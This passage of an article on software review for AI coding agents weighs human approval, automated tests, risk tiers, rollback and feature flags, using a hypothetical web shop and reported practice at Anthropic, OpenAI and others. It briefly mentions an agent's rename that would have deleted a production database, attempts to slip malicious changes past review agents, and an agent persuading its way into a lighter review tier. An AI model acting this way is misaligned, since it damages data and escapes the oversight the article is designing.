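| Honeycomb, peak weekday in April 2026 | 74 | 6 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | 2,500 | 208 |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | 30,000 | 2,500 |

Honeycomb's engineers could share six hours of review among themselves, but Anthropic would need more than 300 full-time reviewers. Five minutes also isn't long enough to understand most changes.

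*Within a Year, Others Will Also Say "Git Is at Its Limit"*, an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, summarises Anthropic's October post about its new source control system, Scion. Anthropic found that a merge queue that locks the whole repository no longer worked with thousands of changes merging in parallel. So it now concentrates on automated tests after the merge and before deployment, and Claude quickly fixes the conflicts that result. Because main may contain code that hasn't yet passed every test, deployment becomes a more important place to stop a bad change.

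People still look at some of this work before it merges. The newsletter Second Thoughts quotes the post as saying that the seven engineers behind Scion and its companion tools review every change to the system, but check its intent instead of reading every line. They often had to tell Claude "no", for example when it broke one of the system's basic constraints or added complexity for hypothetical problems. A reviewer who checks intent can handle more changes and may notice things that tests can't. But when the agent replaced `cust` in the database's name, the change would have looked consistent with the intent of the rename, and only the plan showed that it would delete the database.

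### Holding every change

A team the size of the web shop's can require a person's approval for every change. This rule is simple because nobody has to decide which changes are dangerous, which also removes the risk of mistaking a dangerous change for a safe one.

Routine approvals use up the attention that dangerous changes need. Suppose the shop makes a hundred changes a week. Ten each carry the expected loss of $100 from the earlier example, and the other ninety are harmless. If the reviewer sees only the ten and stops half of the harm, review prevents $500 in losses a week and costs $250. If the reviewer sees all hundred and becomes so inattentive that they stop only a tenth of the harm, review prevents $100 in losses and costs $2,500. Spending less time on each approval would reduce the cost, but the reviewer would probably catch even less.

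Holding every change for automated tests is much easier to defend, because tests don't depend on a reviewer's concentration. Uber has described building and testing every package that a change affects before the change reaches main. If main breaks when thousands of changes are landing each day, it is hard to find the change responsible, and developers can no longer assume that their own work caused a failing test. Uber and Anthropic disagree about when the tests should run. The best time probably depends on how long they take and how quickly the team can repair main.

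### Sorting changes by risk

Anthropic's security team sorts its code into risk tiers and decides how much to automate in each. Clinton says the company reserves human review for "regulated or truly critical code". Agents can approve changes to other code, with the logging and sampling already described.

Several review agents check each pull request, each with a narrow task and its own context. Clinton argues that they don't share blind spots, which is optimistic if they all run on Claude. Other precautions are more convincing. A new review agent starts in shadow mode, where its comments need a person's approval, and the security team tries to get malicious changes past it. Anthropic also tests rules that must always hold, such as that no user can read another's data, and these tests can trigger an extra manual review.

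Clinton's results are all self-reported. The share of pull requests that get substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. The current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and missed the rest. Clinton also reports that Intercom, a customer-service software company, says it approves 19% of its pull requests automatically. Intercom's deployments doubled while downtime from breaking changes fell by 35%. That is encouraging, but other improvements may explain it, and Anthropic sells the tools that both companies use.

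Teams that leave review to habit don't necessarily review the riskiest changes most closely. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests made by people working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors who own little of a project's code are less likely to know what else a change might break, but their AI-assisted changes were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members.

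A team therefore needs fixed rules for which changes wait. Sorting changes into tiers by file path is crude, but an agent can't alter the result with a persuasive explanation. If a pull request touches files in several tiers, the strictest tier's rule should apply to all of it. The agent shouldn't choose the tier, and the file that defines the tiers belongs in the strictest one.

### Merging first and correcting later

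A small team at OpenAI made human review of its agents' code optional. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how the team built a product over five months without writing any code by hand. OpenAI's Codex agents produced about a million lines, and the team merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Few checks can block a merge, and agents often merge their own work. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can read, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive".

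A million lines over 1,500 pull requests is an average of nearly 700 lines each. At 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, careful reading could take up much of an engineer's day.

The argument depends on corrections being quick and easy. Lopopolo's product was an internal beta with hundreds of users inside OpenAI and a few outside testers, so a bad release probably did little damage. The team had also written strict automated rules about how the parts of the program could depend on one another. Even so, engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor code until they gave that job to agents too. Lopopolo says the approach would be irresponsible where throughput is low and that other teams shouldn't expect the same results without a similar investment. The web shop has few changes, real customers and a database that it can't restore by merging a correction, so it should copy very little of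 this approach.

A team can decide separately for each check whether changes should wait for it. The developers of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, moved several slow checks from before the merge to an hourly run afterwards. Two changes that broke a rule about database access then reached main. The check that would have stopped them took about 35 seconds, which is short enough to be worthwhile even if it prevents few mistakes. The developers therefore put it back before the merge and left the others in the hourly run.

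### Rollback and feature flags

A team can often shorten the wait for approval if it first makes mistakes less expensive. Suppose a bad release costs the web shop $50,000 because the shop takes a day to notice and repair it. If the loss grows steadily with time and the shop could restore the old version within ten minutes, the same mistake would cost about $350. Even a perfect reviewer would then save less than a dollar per deployment.

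A lesson in Anthropic's training material shows how this can work with an agent. After a push to main, the agent can release the new version to a test site without asking anyone. Five minutes after the release, a status tool reports how many requests ended in server errors, and a rollback tool restores the previous version if there were too many errors. The agent has a credential only for the test site, and a production release also requires a ticket.

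Rollback works only if the old version can still run, so the web shop would have to rename the column in two releases. If the shop keeps both columns filled between the releases, it can go back to the old code until it deletes the old column, and only that deletion needs careful review. The five-minute check would also miss the label printer, which sends no requests to the shop's pages.

A feature flag is a setting that turns part of a program on or off without a new deployment. The shop could release a redesigned order page with its flag off, then turn it on for staff, and later for 1% of customers. If the page fails at that point, the loss is about a hundredth of what it would be if every customer had the new page, and someone can turn it off in seconds. A flag doesn't help with a migration, because all customers share the same database.

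Turning on a feature flag is also a change, and it may bypass all the holds on code. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an evening when an engineer learned that about 44 tests on a new service weren't running. Claude traced the problem to a flag someone had turned on that morning. The shop should record who changes each flag. If an agent may deploy code behind a flag without approval, a person should decide when customers see it.

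### Which hold fits which change

The web shop could start with the table below and adjust it as it learns how often each kind of change causes trouble. The table applies if tests without secrets start immediately on every push except those that change workflows, whether the shop uses GitHub's option to skip CI approval or another arrangement.

Sorting has to continue after the merge. If a dangerous migration is waiting on main and someone merges a corrected help page, the next deployment contains both, so it needs the same hold as the migration. Some text files also belong in a stricter row than their format suggests. For example, the shop should treat `AGENTS.md` like a workflow file because it changes what agents do next.

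| Change | Hold that fits | Reason | When the shop can wait less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | None in advance; a person checks a sample later | A wrong sentence is easy to correct | Already the lightest option |
| Application code | A person approves the merge for payments, logins and personal data; automated review and sampling cover the rest | Tests catch many ordinary errors, but a leak of personal data is permanent | The code is behind a flag that is off, or the shop has tested its rollback |
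| Workflow files | A person reads the change before CI runs, and a code owner approves the merge | The run uses the agent's version, which can request secrets | Branch jobs can't reach any secrets or internal systems |
| Migrations | A person who knows what else uses the data approves the job that changes the live database | Reverting the code doesn't restore lost data, and other programs may depend on the old structure | The migration only adds something, doesn't lock a busy table, and the old code still works |
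| Infrastructure | A person reads the saved plan and approves that exact plan | A one-word edit can replace a database | The plan shows no deletions, replacements or new permissions, and deletion protection is on |
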